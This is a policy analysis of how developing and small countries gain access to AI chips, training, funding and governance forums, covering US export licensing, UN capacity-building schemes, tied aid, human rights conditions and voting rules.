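| Where the chips or the buyer are | What the seller needs |
|---|---|
| China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo, and companies based there, wherever they operate | A licence |
| Two further groups of countries that the US considers sensitive, which have long included Kazakhstan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates | A licence |
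| Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand | A licence, unless the buyer is an American company and the seller reports the sale |
| Most other countries, such as Kenya or France | Usually no licence, if the chips will not serve companies in the first row |

The bureau added the five countries in the third row, which together have about 600 million people, because it sees a higher risk that chips sold there will end up in China. Friendly relations with Washington evidently do not determine how a country is classified. Singapore, a founding member of Pax Silica, signed the coalition's San Francisco Declaration on 15 November, the same day the department announced the rule in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

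The exemption for American companies may matter most. If Amazon wants to put Nvidia's best chips in a data centre in São Paulo, the seller only has to report the sale, but a Brazilian cloud company in the same city has to wait for a licence. Brazilian hospitals can use the chips in either case, but the rule makes it easier for them to rent from an American company, which has to stop the service if the US government orders it to.

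The rule also closes a gap in the earlier controls. A Chinese company that couldn't buy the chips could rent them in a third country, such as Malaysia. Now a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide companies from China or another embargoed country with more computing power than roughly 760 Nvidia H100s. Linked sites count together towards this limit. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt, so a Chinese online shop can keep renting chips to run them.

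Buyers and data centres have to identify their customers' direct and indirect owners. The bureau also plans to watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and says penalties could include import restrictions and tighter chip controls. A small state would have to police its data centres for the United States or risk losing chips for its own use.

China can still buy some American chips. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped presuming that it would refuse certain licences for China and Macau and began to judge applications case by case (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026)). The conditions include checks against unauthorised remote use and a limit on volume. A company may ship at most half as many of a given chip to China and Macau as it ships to American customers.

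The security case for these controls is that large numbers of chips can train models for weapons design or cyberattacks, and that a ban on shipments does little if the same company can rent the chips in another country. This reasoning is sound for large clusters, but it's harder to see what danger two servers in an Indonesian ministry present. Yet the licence requirement for Indonesia applies to any number of chips, since the limit of 760 chips covers only rentals by companies from embargoed countries.

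### From a request to working chips

To get American chips, a buyer has to accept conditions on its suppliers and security, as the United Arab Emirates did. The Emirati company G42 wanted the chips but had close ties to Chinese suppliers, so in 2023 it began to remove Huawei equipment from its systems. In April 2024 Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42, and the two companies gave the American and Emirati governments binding assurances about security. Microsoft then applied for export licences for data centres in the Emirates.

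By November 2025, Microsoft had installed the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in the United Arab Emirates under licences from the Biden administration, according to its president, Brad Smith. The Trump administration had licensed the equivalent of another 60,400 that September. The Emirati company G42 had to wait until November 2025, 19 months after its deal with Microsoft, for approval to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips for itself. The approval was conditional on G42 meeting strict security and reporting requirements.

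The Emirates had money, cheap energy and the personal attention of President Trump, who had visited Abu Dhabi that May to announce a huge AI campus. Even so, the first chips sent there went to an American company. Few other governments could offer as much, and a country that needs only a few hundred chips would have little leverage to get officials in Washington to act faster.

### Complete American systems and scarce Chinese chips

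The United States also wants to sell more AI abroad. An executive order of July 2025 set up the American AI Exports Program, under which groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data centres, networks, models, security and applications for uses such as health or farming. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help, but the companies must still obey export controls. A country with few engineers benefits from receiving parts that already work together. But replacing one of them later may be difficult, and the terms could become political. In August 2026 the White House was reportedly drafting plans to make countries choose between American and Chinese AI (Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026)).

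China has far fewer AI chips to export. Huawei's output is a small fraction of Nvidia's, and most of it is wanted by Chinese developers, who are short of chips. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that her country would install 3,000 of Huawei's AI processors. Her office withdrew the statement a day later, and Huawei denied having sold any of these chips there.

China's own controls apply mainly to materials and companies. In October 2025 it announced that foreign products containing small amounts of its rare earths would need licences, and that it would review applications involving advanced chips case by case. It suspended the measure a month later in a truce with the United States. ORF Middle East reported that in April 2026 China ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from Beijing to Singapore. The Chinese government may therefore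 still have power over a developer with Chinese roots after it moves abroad, and a government that relies on that developer's products has to take this into account.

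## Training, shared computing and funds for developing countries

A government that can't afford chips or engineers may ask for aid. Since 2024 the UN, development banks and individual states have announced training, shared computing and funds nominally worth billions of dollars. So far, most of what they have visibly delivered is courses.

The UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024, as Mills (2026) notes in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*. The United States led the first, in March, and China led the second, in July, which dealt specifically with capacity-building. Each had well over a hundred co-sponsors, and the United States co-sponsored the Chinese text. Neither resolution set aside any money. That September, in the Global Digital Compact, governments asked Secretary-General António Guterres to suggest voluntary ways of paying for capacity-building.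 The United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, a page that tracks progress on the Compact, marks this milestone as completed because he submitted his report, but the fund he proposed does not exist yet.

### The network of training centres

The UN's Global Network of Centres for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building links universities and institutes that can help other countries. A government nominates a centre, and the centre lists the services it can provide in an "offer sheet", such as a course for regulators or time on its computers. Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* (2026), a record of a session at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, traces the idea to a call by Saudi Arabia and Kenya. By then, 14 countries had nominated institutions.

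The network formally opened in Geneva on 5 July, the day before the UN's Global Dialogue, with members from 19 countries and organisations. Guterres said on 17 July that there were more than 20 nominating countries, Global Issues reported. Those that signed at the ceremony included Brazil, China, India, Kenya, the African Union and Germany, the only large Western economy to sign there.

Fudan University in Shanghai says one of its centres led the interim secretariat and the drafting of the rules, though it may emphasise its own part. The centre prepared the launch with institutions from India, Senegal and other countries. Whoever runs the secretariat can influence which courses become standard, but members from such different countries would probably notice a curriculum built around one country's products.

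The members plan a shared curriculum, open computing and data, and exchanges of knowledge. Shanghai Municipal Government's *UN-promoted global AI network established in Geneva* (2026) reports that the Fudan centre had already trained officials and researchers from developing countries in AI ethics, security and international cooperation. This training is useful, but it began before the network did, so it should not be counted among the network's results.

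Offer sheets are also based on what the centres have, which may differ from what a country lacks. In Lesotho, for instance, the first question is how to run computers with limited energy and water, according to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies' *UN Digital Cooperation Day 2026* programme. The office's "Blueprint", an online tool that helps a government write and cost a national AI strategy, was first used there. Many governments need this help, since 84% of the least developed countries had no such strategy in 2024. Even with a strategy, though, Lesotho would still need someone to pay for the power supply.

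### The proposed $3 billion fund

Guterres wants a Global Fund for AI to pay for skills, data, affordable computing power and "inclusive ecosystems", presumably the local companies and institutions that would use the other three. In New Delhi he set a target of $3 billion and said this was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres* (2026). That is true only of companies with annual revenue above $300 billion, and there are very few of them.

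The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) sets out the plan behind the speech and sorts countries into five tiers. Tier 0 countries have unreliable electricity and internet, few experts and usually no strategy, while tier 4 countries develop leading models. With $1 billion to $3 billion, the fund would try to move a group of tier 0 countries up to tier 1 within two to four years. By then each should have basic computing in a university or government office, a small group of specialists and its first trials in areas such as health or farming. The money would come mainly as grants because private investors see too little return in these countries.

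All contributions would be voluntary, and most of the money would come from governments and charitable foundations. The United Nations also suggests that large technology platforms donate 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of relevant transactions. To raise $3 billion that way, the platforms would have to process transactions worth between $6 trillion and $30 trillion. The suggested model is an airline ticket charge that has raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006, or roughly $130 million a year. Passengers in countries such as France have to pay that charge by law, so a voluntary version may well raise less.

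Donors could also promise payments over 10 to 20 years. If those promises were binding, the fund could sell bonds against them and spend the proceeds at once, as the vaccine alliance Gavi does. Another option is for creditors to cancel part of a country's debt if it spends the same amount on AI. This helps only a country that was going to repay that debt, because otherwise the government has to find new money for AI.

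A steering committee of donors, UN bodies, recipients' representatives and others would run the fund, and independent experts would judge proposals. The plan does not specify how many seats recipients would get. The fund would publish contributions and decisions, and it could tie payments to results. This would discourage waste, but a country that missed its target because of power cuts might lose the grant it needed for a generator.

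No government or company appears to have publicly pledged money to the fund. Guterres promised in July 2026 to present recommendations for it "soon". When he spoke at a summit in Barbados on 23 November, allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) still described the fund as his proposal. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to find donors. The United States is unlikely to be an early one, because it objects to a UN role in AI.

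### Courses from China, India and Saudi Arabia

National training programmes have moved faster, since one government can start them alone. In July 2026 Xi Jinping promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years (China Economic Review, *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations*, 2026). That is 1,000 places a year, or seven or eight for each of the roughly 130 developing countries. This could be enough to staff a regulator's AI office in a small state, but it would hardly change a national workforce. China also plans AI application centres with regional groups such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), and wants to bring its AI weather-warning system, Mazu, to 30 countries.

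India has offered foreign officials free courses since 1964. An Indian diplomat said in New Delhi that it now offers about 10,000 places a year across nearly 400 courses, according to Digital Watch. Only some courses are about AI, and he promised more without giving a number. Other contributions at the session were also in kind. Brazil, for example, named two federal universities that would join the UN network.

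A Saudi centre affiliated with UNESCO has reported more detailed results. It aims to train 25,000 women worldwide in three years, through a 26-hour online course that ends in a Microsoft certificate. In the first year 29,000 women registered and about 6,000, from 86 countries, finished. The centre's reported completion rate of 89% probably covers only the women who got a place and started, since about a fifth of those who registered finished. Kenya has used a version of the course for more than 300 women in its foreign ministry.

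### Development banks and regional programmes

The World Bank lends far more than these courses cost, though little of its lending is labelled "AI". In 2024 it approved a programme of about $2.5 billion to widen internet access and digital public services in Eastern and Southern Africa over eight years. It and the African Development Bank also aim to connect 300 million Africans to electricity by 2030. AI depends on the internet access and electricity these projects supply. The poorest borrowers get low interest rates or grants, but governments have to repay most loans even if the project disappoints.

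The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme launched the AI 10 Billion Initiative in February 2026. They hope to raise $1 billion a year for ten years from governments, development lenders and private investors, according to UNDP (2026). Staff will first analyse where AI could make a country's economy more productive, then prepare projects and bring them to investors. The initiative begins in five countries and should reach twenty by the end of 2027. In October the partners were still moving "from launch to delivery" and reported no spending on projects.

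The initiative expects to contribute to 25 million jobs. Its $10 billion comes to $400 per job, far less than it costs to create one, so most of the jobs would depend on money from elsewhere. An earlier and even vaguer promise came from a summit in early 2025, which resolved to create a $60 billion AI fund for Africa. A few months later, the United Nations warned that several recent announcements of this kind did not clearly identify where the money would come from. Even if that fund covered all of Africa, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might get nothing from the schemes announced by then.

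In South-East Asia, the ASEAN Foundation runs AI Ready ASEAN with $5 million from Google's charitable arm. The programme aims to teach basic AI skills to 5.5 million people, at about 90 cents each. That can pay for a short online lesson or part of a trainer's day, and perhaps for reaching people who have never used AI, but not for training engineers.

| Programme | Promised | Period | Delivered so far | Who controls the spending? | Who can apply? |
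|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN network of centres | Courses, computing and data, with no fixed sum | From July 2026 | A cooperation agreement, plus members' existing courses | Each centre | Governments, by nominating a centre |
| Proposed UN fund | $3 billion | 2–4 years for the first countries | No public pledges | A steering committee, if created | Countries in tiers 0 and 1 first |
| China | 5,000 training places | 5 years | Some courses; no total yet for the new places | Chinese government | Developing countries |
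| India | About 10,000 places a year in all subjects | Since 1964 | Officials from 160 countries trained; AI share unclear | Indian government | Officials from partner countries |
| Saudi women's course | 25,000 places | 3 years | About 6,000 women by February 2026 | Saudi centre | Women worldwide |
| World Bank, Eastern and Southern Africa | About $2.5 billion for digital access | 8 years from 2024 | First loans approved | Borrowing governments, under bank rules | Governments in the region |
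| AI 10 Billion | $1 billion a year, still to be raised | 10 years | Preparation | Each lender or investor | Five African countries first |
| AI Ready ASEAN | $5 million for 5.5 million people | About 2½ years | Courses since 2025 | ASEAN Foundation | People in ASEAN countries |

### What the money could buy

The sums in the table total about $15.5 billion, but only the World Bank's $2.5 billion and Google's $5 million have an identified payer. Microsoft budgeted $3.3 billion for the first of its AI data centres at Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, more than Guterres wants for all the poorest countries together. The European Union has announced €200 billion of investment in AI.

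As this comparison shows, the fund would be far too small to build frontier models, but it could do more for modest needs. If 40 countries shared the $3 billion equally over four years, each would get almost $19 million a year. Two servers able to run a strong open-weight model, with electricity and four engineers, cost about $374,000 a year on the assumptions used earlier, so each country could pay for 50 such installations. That might serve most ministries, universities and large hospitals in a country of five million people.

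At the Barbados summit, participants proposed that governments, businesses and foundations set up regional pools of AI chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Pooling makes sense because a single university may need many chips for two weeks and none for the next two months. If ten countries bought eight servers with a total of 64 chips for $2.8 million and kept them busy 70% of the time, each country would get about 39,000 chip-hours a year. If adapting a model to a local language took 2,000 chip-hours, that would be enough for 19 adaptations. But the members would have to agree on whose work goes first, and the country that hosts the machines could cut off the others' access.

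The UN's Scientific Panel would put more of the money into data. In a brief published the day before the summit, it described three ways for a country to gain AI capacity: use existing systems, run or adapt open models, or build its own. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports the panel's finding that data has the highest reuse value but attracts the least investment. For instance, a well-checked collection of medical questions in Amharic can test this year's model and improve the next one, while chips bought today will be old in five years. The finding is persuasive, but a ministry still needs some computing before it can use the data.

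### Why trained people leave

Training alone can give people more reason to leave. Suppose a course teaches a programmer in Malawi to adapt language models. An employer in London might pay $80,000 a year for that skill. The ministry at home pays $9,000, has no suitable chips, and loses power several times a week. If the programmer moves, the London employer benefits from training that a donor funded to help Malawi.

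The three shortages make each other worse. Nobody installs chips without power, and companies have no reason to hire people to use chips they don't have. A donor that pays only for courses is therefore training people who may emigrate. The United Nations suggests incentives for graduates to stay and work that emigrants can do from abroad to help. It also expects basic computing capacity and local AI companies to limit emigration by creating skilled jobs.

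Emigration can also benefit the home country, because emigrants send money back and some return with experience and contacts. In the 1990s the chance of an American visa drew many Indians into computer science, and those who stayed or came back helped to build India's software industry. But India had a large domestic market and many engineering colleges. A country that trains 30 specialists and loses 20 may not have enough left to teach the next class. Remote work lets a programmer live and pay taxes in Malawi while working for a foreign employer, but it needs a steady connection and doesn't provide engineers for the government.

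### What the evaluations show

Most programmes publish how many people they trained, but readers can't tell much from that number about what those people did afterwards. The 2025 United Nations report cites a German course for policymakers as proof that technical help works, because over 87% of graduates "implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". It doesn't give the number of graduates or compare them with similar officials who didn't take the course. The figure's meaning is also unclear, since one official can't implement a national strategy alone. The governments that sent people may already have been writing a strategy.

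A convincing test would compare people who got a place with similar people who didn't. When a course has too many applicants, the organisers can choose by lottery and check both groups' jobs, pay and country of residence two years later. The organisers of the Saudi course, which had 29,000 registrations, could have done this cheaply. None of the training programmes in the table seems to have a published evaluation of this kind.

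Nicholas Otis and colleagues ran such an experiment on access to AI itself, following 640 small-business owners in Kenya for five months. Half of them, chosen at random, got an adviser based on GPT-4 through WhatsApp, and the rest got a standard business guide. On average the AI adviser made no difference to sales and profits, but equal access to it widened the gap between owners. Those whose businesses were already doing well gained about 15%, while those who were struggling did about 8% worse, perhaps because they asked about harder problems.

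A World Bank team found better results in Nigeria, where it chose secondary-school students at random for a six-week after-school programme. The students practised English with Microsoft's chatbot while teachers guided them. Their English scores rose by about 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 59th percentile. The programme also provided computers, teachers and extra hours of study, so the gain can't be attributed to the chatbot alone. Both experiments used models that are now old, but together they suggest that guidance matters a good deal, which favours programmes that pay for teachers and support as well as chatbot accounts.

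The evidence on shared computing is thinner. A UNDP study of six computing installations in African countries examines how such an investment can become a lasting national capability. Six cases can reveal common mistakes, such as buying machines before hiring anyone to run them, but they can't establish how much more research or business a country gets than it would by renting machines abroad. No controlled comparison of the two appears to exist. According to UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the Scientific Panel also considers numbers for compute, models and training an incomplete measure.

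### Aid that comes with a supplier

Donors often tie aid to products from their own countries, and they have some good reasons to do so. Legislatures more readily approve aid that supports jobs at home, and a supplier the donor already knows can start quickly and take responsibility for security. Donating computing time also costs a cloud company less than its list price, especially when the machines would otherwise be idle. The United Nations openly relies on such motives when it suggests that companies offer services at cost or below market rates in exchange for access to new markets and skilled staff.

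Recipients object first that tied aid buys less. The OECD has long estimated that tying aid raises the cost of goods and services by 15% to 30%. At those rates, a tied grant of $10 million buys what $7.7 million to $8.7 million would buy on the open market. Recipients also worry about depending on the supplier after the gift ends. If a health ministry builds its records system with $1 million of free credits from one cloud company, it must either pay that company's normal prices or rebuild the system when the credits run out. Training can create the same dependence. The certificate at the end of the Saudi programme covers AI on Microsoft's own cloud.

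Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants every country to be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, Xinhua reported from the summit. The simplest way for a recipient to get this is cash and an open tender, which a pooled fund could offer. But donors are reluctant to give up control of the money, and some recipients can't run a complicated tender or maintain what they buy. A tied offer can then be better than none, if the ministry can export its data and run its software on another company's machines, and knows from the start what it will pay in the first year without the subsidy.

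## How a country's size and political system affect its participation

At the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva, China's industry minister said that all countries have an equal right to develop AI and benefit from it, whatever their "size, strength, or social system", according to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, an automatic transcript of the first day's plenary. In practice, small states struggle to staff the forums, and states that others distrust may not get invitations or export licences.

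### How many countries take part

In September 2024, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* reported that 118 countries had taken part in none of seven major AI initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries had taken part in all of them, and 68 in at least one but not all. The initiatives were the OECD's and the G20's AI principles, the group that drafted the Council of Europe's convention, a 2022 declaration by ministers of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), a 2023 statement by G7 ministers, and the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. A country's membership of the EU or the African Union did not count as taking part.

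The seven countries with the full score were Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, the members of the G7. No other country could have reached that score, because the sample included a G7 statement. The advisory body also left out regional initiatives and UN texts such as UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which many of the 118 countries have endorsed. The count therefore measures membership in groups started mostly by rich countries, and it may understate what other countries were doing elsewhere.

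Two large groupings, WAICO and Pax Silica, have appeared since then. Of the 37 states named as signatories of WAICO's agreement, 28 had not taken part in any of the seven initiatives. Neither had Paraguay or Qatar, which joined Pax Silica. A rough recount by the same method adds these 30 states.

| UN regional group | Members | In none of the seven, 2024 | Still in none after adding WAICO and Pax Silica |
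|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 48 | 38 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 | 30 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 20 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 | 0 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 193 | 118 | 88 |

The true total is probably below 88, because other Pax Silica signatories may be newcomers too. Counting the New Delhi declaration would lower the total further, since about 90 countries and organisations endorsed it, while only 75 countries had taken part in any of the original seven initiatives. The number of countries in every initiative has fallen from seven to zero, because no G7 member has signed WAICO's agreement.

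A signature is also weak evidence of participation. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) reported that over 100 countries still lacked a meaningful voice, even though India and the African Union had helped to shape the Paris summit. Some countries also don't attend forums that are open to all. The co-chairs of the Geneva Dialogue counted delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, so about 30 UN members stayed away.

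### What a small delegation misses

Travel is the first expense. In April 2026, the Group of 77 (2026) asked for travel support so that developing countries could attend the Dialogue. If a ministry sent two people to six AI meetings a year and each trip cost $3,500 per person, it would spend $42,000. That would pay more than four programmers for a year at the $9,000 salary assumed earlier for Malawi.

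An official who attends the Geneva meeting alone has to choose between sessions held at the same time. eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), a timetable of the meeting, lists the session on closing AI divides at the same hour as the one on AI's social and economic effects, and the session on safety at the same hour as the one on human rights. Two other large UN technology events also took place in Geneva that week.

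Every government that spoke at the Dialogue had the same three minutes, and the chairs cut off both the Republic of Congo's foreign minister and the American representative. The United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, a transcript of the second day, shows that the chairs then closed the government session while countries were still waiting to speak, and invited them to email their statements. The United States can also put its case to the Security Council or directly to China's president, but a small state that misses its turn at the Dialogue has few other chances to reach so many governments.

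A shortage of specialists is harder to fix than the problem of travel. The Government of Lesotho's *Country Statement of the Kingdom of Lesotho* (2026) argues that without skills and institutions, countries cannot "negotiate global rules from an informed position". The same few officials may have to review a draft standard, answer parliament and buy software for the tax office in the same week. Finding help also takes time. A UN directory that officials presented in Geneva covers 623 initiatives by 66 UN bodies, and only 87 of these involve more than one body.

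Small states partly make up for their size by speaking through groups. Lesotho endorsed the statements of the Group of 77 and the African Group and added a short one of its own. This saves work, but the Group of 77 has more than 130 members and tends to keep only the wording that none of them opposes. Smaller groups can be more specific. Rwanda's minister told the Dialogue that 49 African countries had adopted a joint declaration on AI in Kigali in 2025 and were now harmonising their rules so that start-ups do not face different ones in each market.

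The Dialogue provided interpretation in six languages. If these were the UN's official six, as is usual, Brazilian and Vietnamese delegates had to work in a foreign language. Language is one of the few obstacles that some poor countries avoid, because English is an official language in Lesotho and Kenya, as it is in Singapore.

Some forums also expect a country to contribute something. For example, a government needs testers to take part in joint tests. When AI companies met the G7 leaders at Evian, Canada and Italy each had a national company at the meeting, but Lesotho has no such company to send. Singapore has only about six million people, but it has built up expertise that others want. In May 2026 it hosted a meeting on AI safety research with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, according to GovInsider's *Sustained efforts needed to build global trust in an AI-driven era*.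 Chile's minister named AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework, among the standards that countries should use.

### Vetting, sovereignty and inspection

A country's politics matter most when the goods are sensitive. US chip export rules, for example, treat buyers largely according to their country, so a hospital in Hanoi may have to wait for a licence because of what other buyers in Vietnam might do with the chips.

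Governments that fear this kind of control often appeal to sovereignty. In Geneva, Zambia spoke for the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, which China helped to found. The group said that every country has the right to choose its own path in AI and protect its "technological sovereignty". It also wanted foreign developers to obey the laws of the countries where people use their products, and urged states not to impose unilateral economic measures that break international law.

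Much of what governments ask for in the name of sovereignty is reasonable. Mali's minister, for instance, wanted countries of the South to control the collection, storage and analysis of their own data. But a government that can make a foreign company keep patient records in the country may also be able to make it hand over a journalist's messages. Switzerland, speaking for the Freedom Online Coalition, warned of arbitrary surveillance using AI. Media Rights Agenda's *Freedom Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) describes the coalition as an alliance of 41 countries that promotes internet freedom. European governments also use the word "sovereignty", mostly when discussing dependence on American companies. Governments disagree over whether outsiders may object to what a government does with the technology once it controls it.

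Distrust of inspection blocks the agreements that might settle such doubts. Chatham House argues that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes, and that the United States has no incentive to bind its own industry by treaty. The concern about access has some basis, because an inspector who can copy a model's weights can pass them to a competitor. It is less convincing for Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, although their developers still keep the training methods secret. Countries without frontier developers would risk little from inspections and could learn a lot from them, but they have no models of their own to offer for inspection in exchange.

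### Five countries in the forums

Lesotho, Kenya, Singapore, Brazil and Vietnam all belong to the Group of 77, but they have had very different results.

| Country | Joined | Received | Shut out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesotho (about 2 million people) | WAICO | First use of the UN's tool for planning an AI strategy | All seven initiatives in the 2024 count; the network of testing institutes |
| Kenya (over 50 million) | Bletchley and Seoul declarations, network of testing institutes, WAICO, UN network of training centres | Safety tests in Kiswahili; a UNESCO and Oxford course for officials | Any right to see British or American test results before a model's release |
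| Singapore (about 6 million) | GPAI, network of testing institutes, Pax Silica | A leading part in designing joint tests | Advanced American chips without a licence, unless the buyer is American |
| Brazil (over 200 million) | OECD and G20 principles, GPAI, WAICO, UN network of training centres | A say in the OECD's AI work; a nominee on the International AI Safety Report's panel | The founding of the testing network; advanced American chips, on the same terms as Singapore |
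| Vietnam (about 100 million) | WAICO, UN network of training centres | Basic AI courses through ASEAN | All seven initiatives in the 2024 count; the testing network; long on a US list of countries that need a licence for advanced chips |

None of the five has been able to sign the Council of Europe's convention so far, because none took part in drafting it. None appears to have a publicly announced right to early use of a restricted American model.

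Population explains little of this pattern. Vietnam has about 16 times as many people as Singapore but took part in none of the seven early initiatives. Money and expertise explain more, but Kenya got into the testing network despite being much poorer than Brazil, which did not help to found it. Kenya has put a good deal of effort into AI diplomacy. It called with Saudi Arabia for the UN network of training centres, and in February 2026 its UN ambassador hosted a discussion with South Korea's, according to the *Summary Multilateral AI Diplomacy Feb 5* (2026).

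Because Kenya belongs to the network, the institutes included Kiswahili in their multilingual tests, which did not cover Vietnamese. Kenya also aims to train 20,000 public officials in AI governance by 2027, which would ease its shortage of specialists if the training is effective.

Vietnam's one-party system may have contributed to its absence, but democracy was evidently not a requirement, since Britain invited China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to Bletchley. Lesotho has an elected government and was left out of the same seven initiatives as Vietnam. Hosts seem to have invited countries that had technology, money or regional influence, and acceptable politics did little to help a country with none of these.

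WAICO has changed the number of forums that Lesotho and Vietnam belong to, but neither country has received anything through it yet because its agreement is not in force.

### Who invoked human rights in Geneva

The Dialogue gives unusually direct evidence of how governments divide over human rights, because so many of them addressed the same agenda. EJIL: Talk! compared several written statements, and the two plenary transcripts contain more.

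| Wording | Speakers |
|---|---|
| International human rights law | EU, Australia, the Netherlands, Uruguay, Switzerland for the Freedom Online Coalition |
| Human rights in general | Botswana, Eswatini, France, India, Indonesia, Ireland, Mozambique, Qatar |
| "Fundamental rights" or "people's rights" | Kenya, Lesotho, Malawi |
| No mention of human rights | Group of 77 and China, Group of Friends, China, Japan, Singapore, Türkiye, United Kingdom, United States |

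The European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) calls the EU's approach "grounded in international human rights law". The American representative spoke about preserving citizens' liberty, and Singapore's minister spoke about trust. The table is only a rough guide, because some speakers ran out of time and others may have sent longer texts.

The groups do not match countries' political systems. Eswatini and Qatar, where monarchs hold most of the power, both called for respect for human rights. Japan, a democracy, did not, and neither did the British minister, although Britain has signed the Council of Europe's convention. Mentioning human rights in a three-minute speech commits a government to nothing, so it is weak evidence of how that government will treat its people.

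Omitting the phrase "human rights" is also weak evidence of a state's position. Uruguay's delegation read the statement of the Group of 77 (2026), which mentions sovereignty, human oversight, safeguards against discrimination and respect for international law, but not human rights. In its own statement, Uruguay explicitly invoked human rights law. The group statement left it out most likely because a bloc that includes both Uruguay and Iran could not agree on more. Relying on group statements therefore saves small states work, but the language is vaguer and their own views can be left out of the debate.

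Some people in developing countries see human rights and access to AI as compatible goals. The Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), from civil society groups in the South, calls for AI development based on human rights and for public investment in computing. It blames a few American and Chinese companies for the South's dependence and demands an end to their impunity.

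### Conditions that protect and conditions that exclude

Supporters of human rights conditions argue that the people whom an AI system watches or scores have no vote in an international forum. If a donor pays for facial recognition cameras, a police force may use them to find stolen cars at first and protesters later. The donor has the most influence before it hands over the equipment, when it can insist on a court order for each search, a record of who used the system, and a place for people to complain. Eswatini's prime minister also wanted binding safeguards, including rules that auditors can check and remedies that people can use.

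Opponents point out that meeting conditions costs money and that rich countries usually write them. Indonesia's minister summed up her country's position as "capacity before compliance", although she also wanted human rights to be central to AI governance. Malawi's minister described a choice between taking unacceptable risks and being left behind, because his country has to meet the same standards as others with far less money. A poor state may favour an independent regulator but be unable to pay for one. If membership depends on already having a regulator, the state never gets the help it needs to set one up.

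The charge that rights are a pretext is hard to prove or dismiss. Security interests outweigh rights in some groups. Pax Silica's members include Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which hold no competitive national elections, and its declared aims concern supply chains. This shows that the United States will overlook rights when it wants a partner, but not that it uses rights to keep others out. In the five-country example, nearly every exclusion is explained by the lack of an invitation, the lack of an institute or a chip licence. None of the five appears to have lost a place over a formal finding about its human rights record.

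A condition is easier to defend when it applies to a particular use and comes with help to meet it. The Netherlands publishes a register of about 1,500 algorithms that nearly 350 public bodies use. A donor could ask for a similar entry for each system it funds, and pay the clerk who writes it. Lesotho could meet that condition within weeks. Barring a whole country from training or safety warnings because of its government's record protects nobody and leaves hospitals and utilities there less prepared. The argument for refusing access is much stronger for surveillance tools, or for a model that can break into computers.

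### Voting rules and who stays

The way a forum makes decisions affects how much influence a small member state has. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) compares the main options. It is a rough research note that relies partly on conversations with language models, so its details may be unreliable. According to a study it cites, about 45% of 266 international organisations after the Second World War decided by majority, 35% by unanimity and 20% by weighted votes.

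| Rule | What a small state gets | Do powerful states stay? |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus or unanimity | The power to block, if it is present and willing to object | Usually, because nobody can outvote them |
| One state, one vote | The same vote as the largest state, and real strength in a bloc | Often only if decisions do not bind them |
| Weighted voting | Very little alone; a share of a seat if it joins others | More readily, if the formula favours them |

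Small states can seldom use consensus rules to block a decision, even though those rules appear to protect them best. If Lesotho's only delegate is in another room when the chair asks for objections, Lesotho is counted as agreeing. If the delegate is there, objecting alone may annoy a government that pays for Lesotho's clinics. The United States risks much less by objecting alone. Forethought also cites a survey in which staff of international organisations thought that consensus rules made it harder to solve problems.

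With one vote per state, the 118 countries in none of the early initiatives would hold 61% of the votes in the UN General Assembly, enough for a simple majority but not for two-thirds. The United States lost the vote on the Scientific Panel and still sent a representative to Geneva five months later. This carried little risk because neither the Panel nor the Dialogue can bind it. A body with power over models or chips would be a harder test of whether countries keep participating after being outvoted, and WAICO's Council has not yet held its first vote.

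Weighted voting is common in development banks and is also used at the International Monetary Fund, where votes mostly follow the size of a country's economy. The most important decisions there need 85% of the vote, and the United States is the only member that can block them alone. Small members form groups that each elect one director. Developing countries have long complained that this system gives them too little influence over the terms of loans, but the biggest contributors have stayed.

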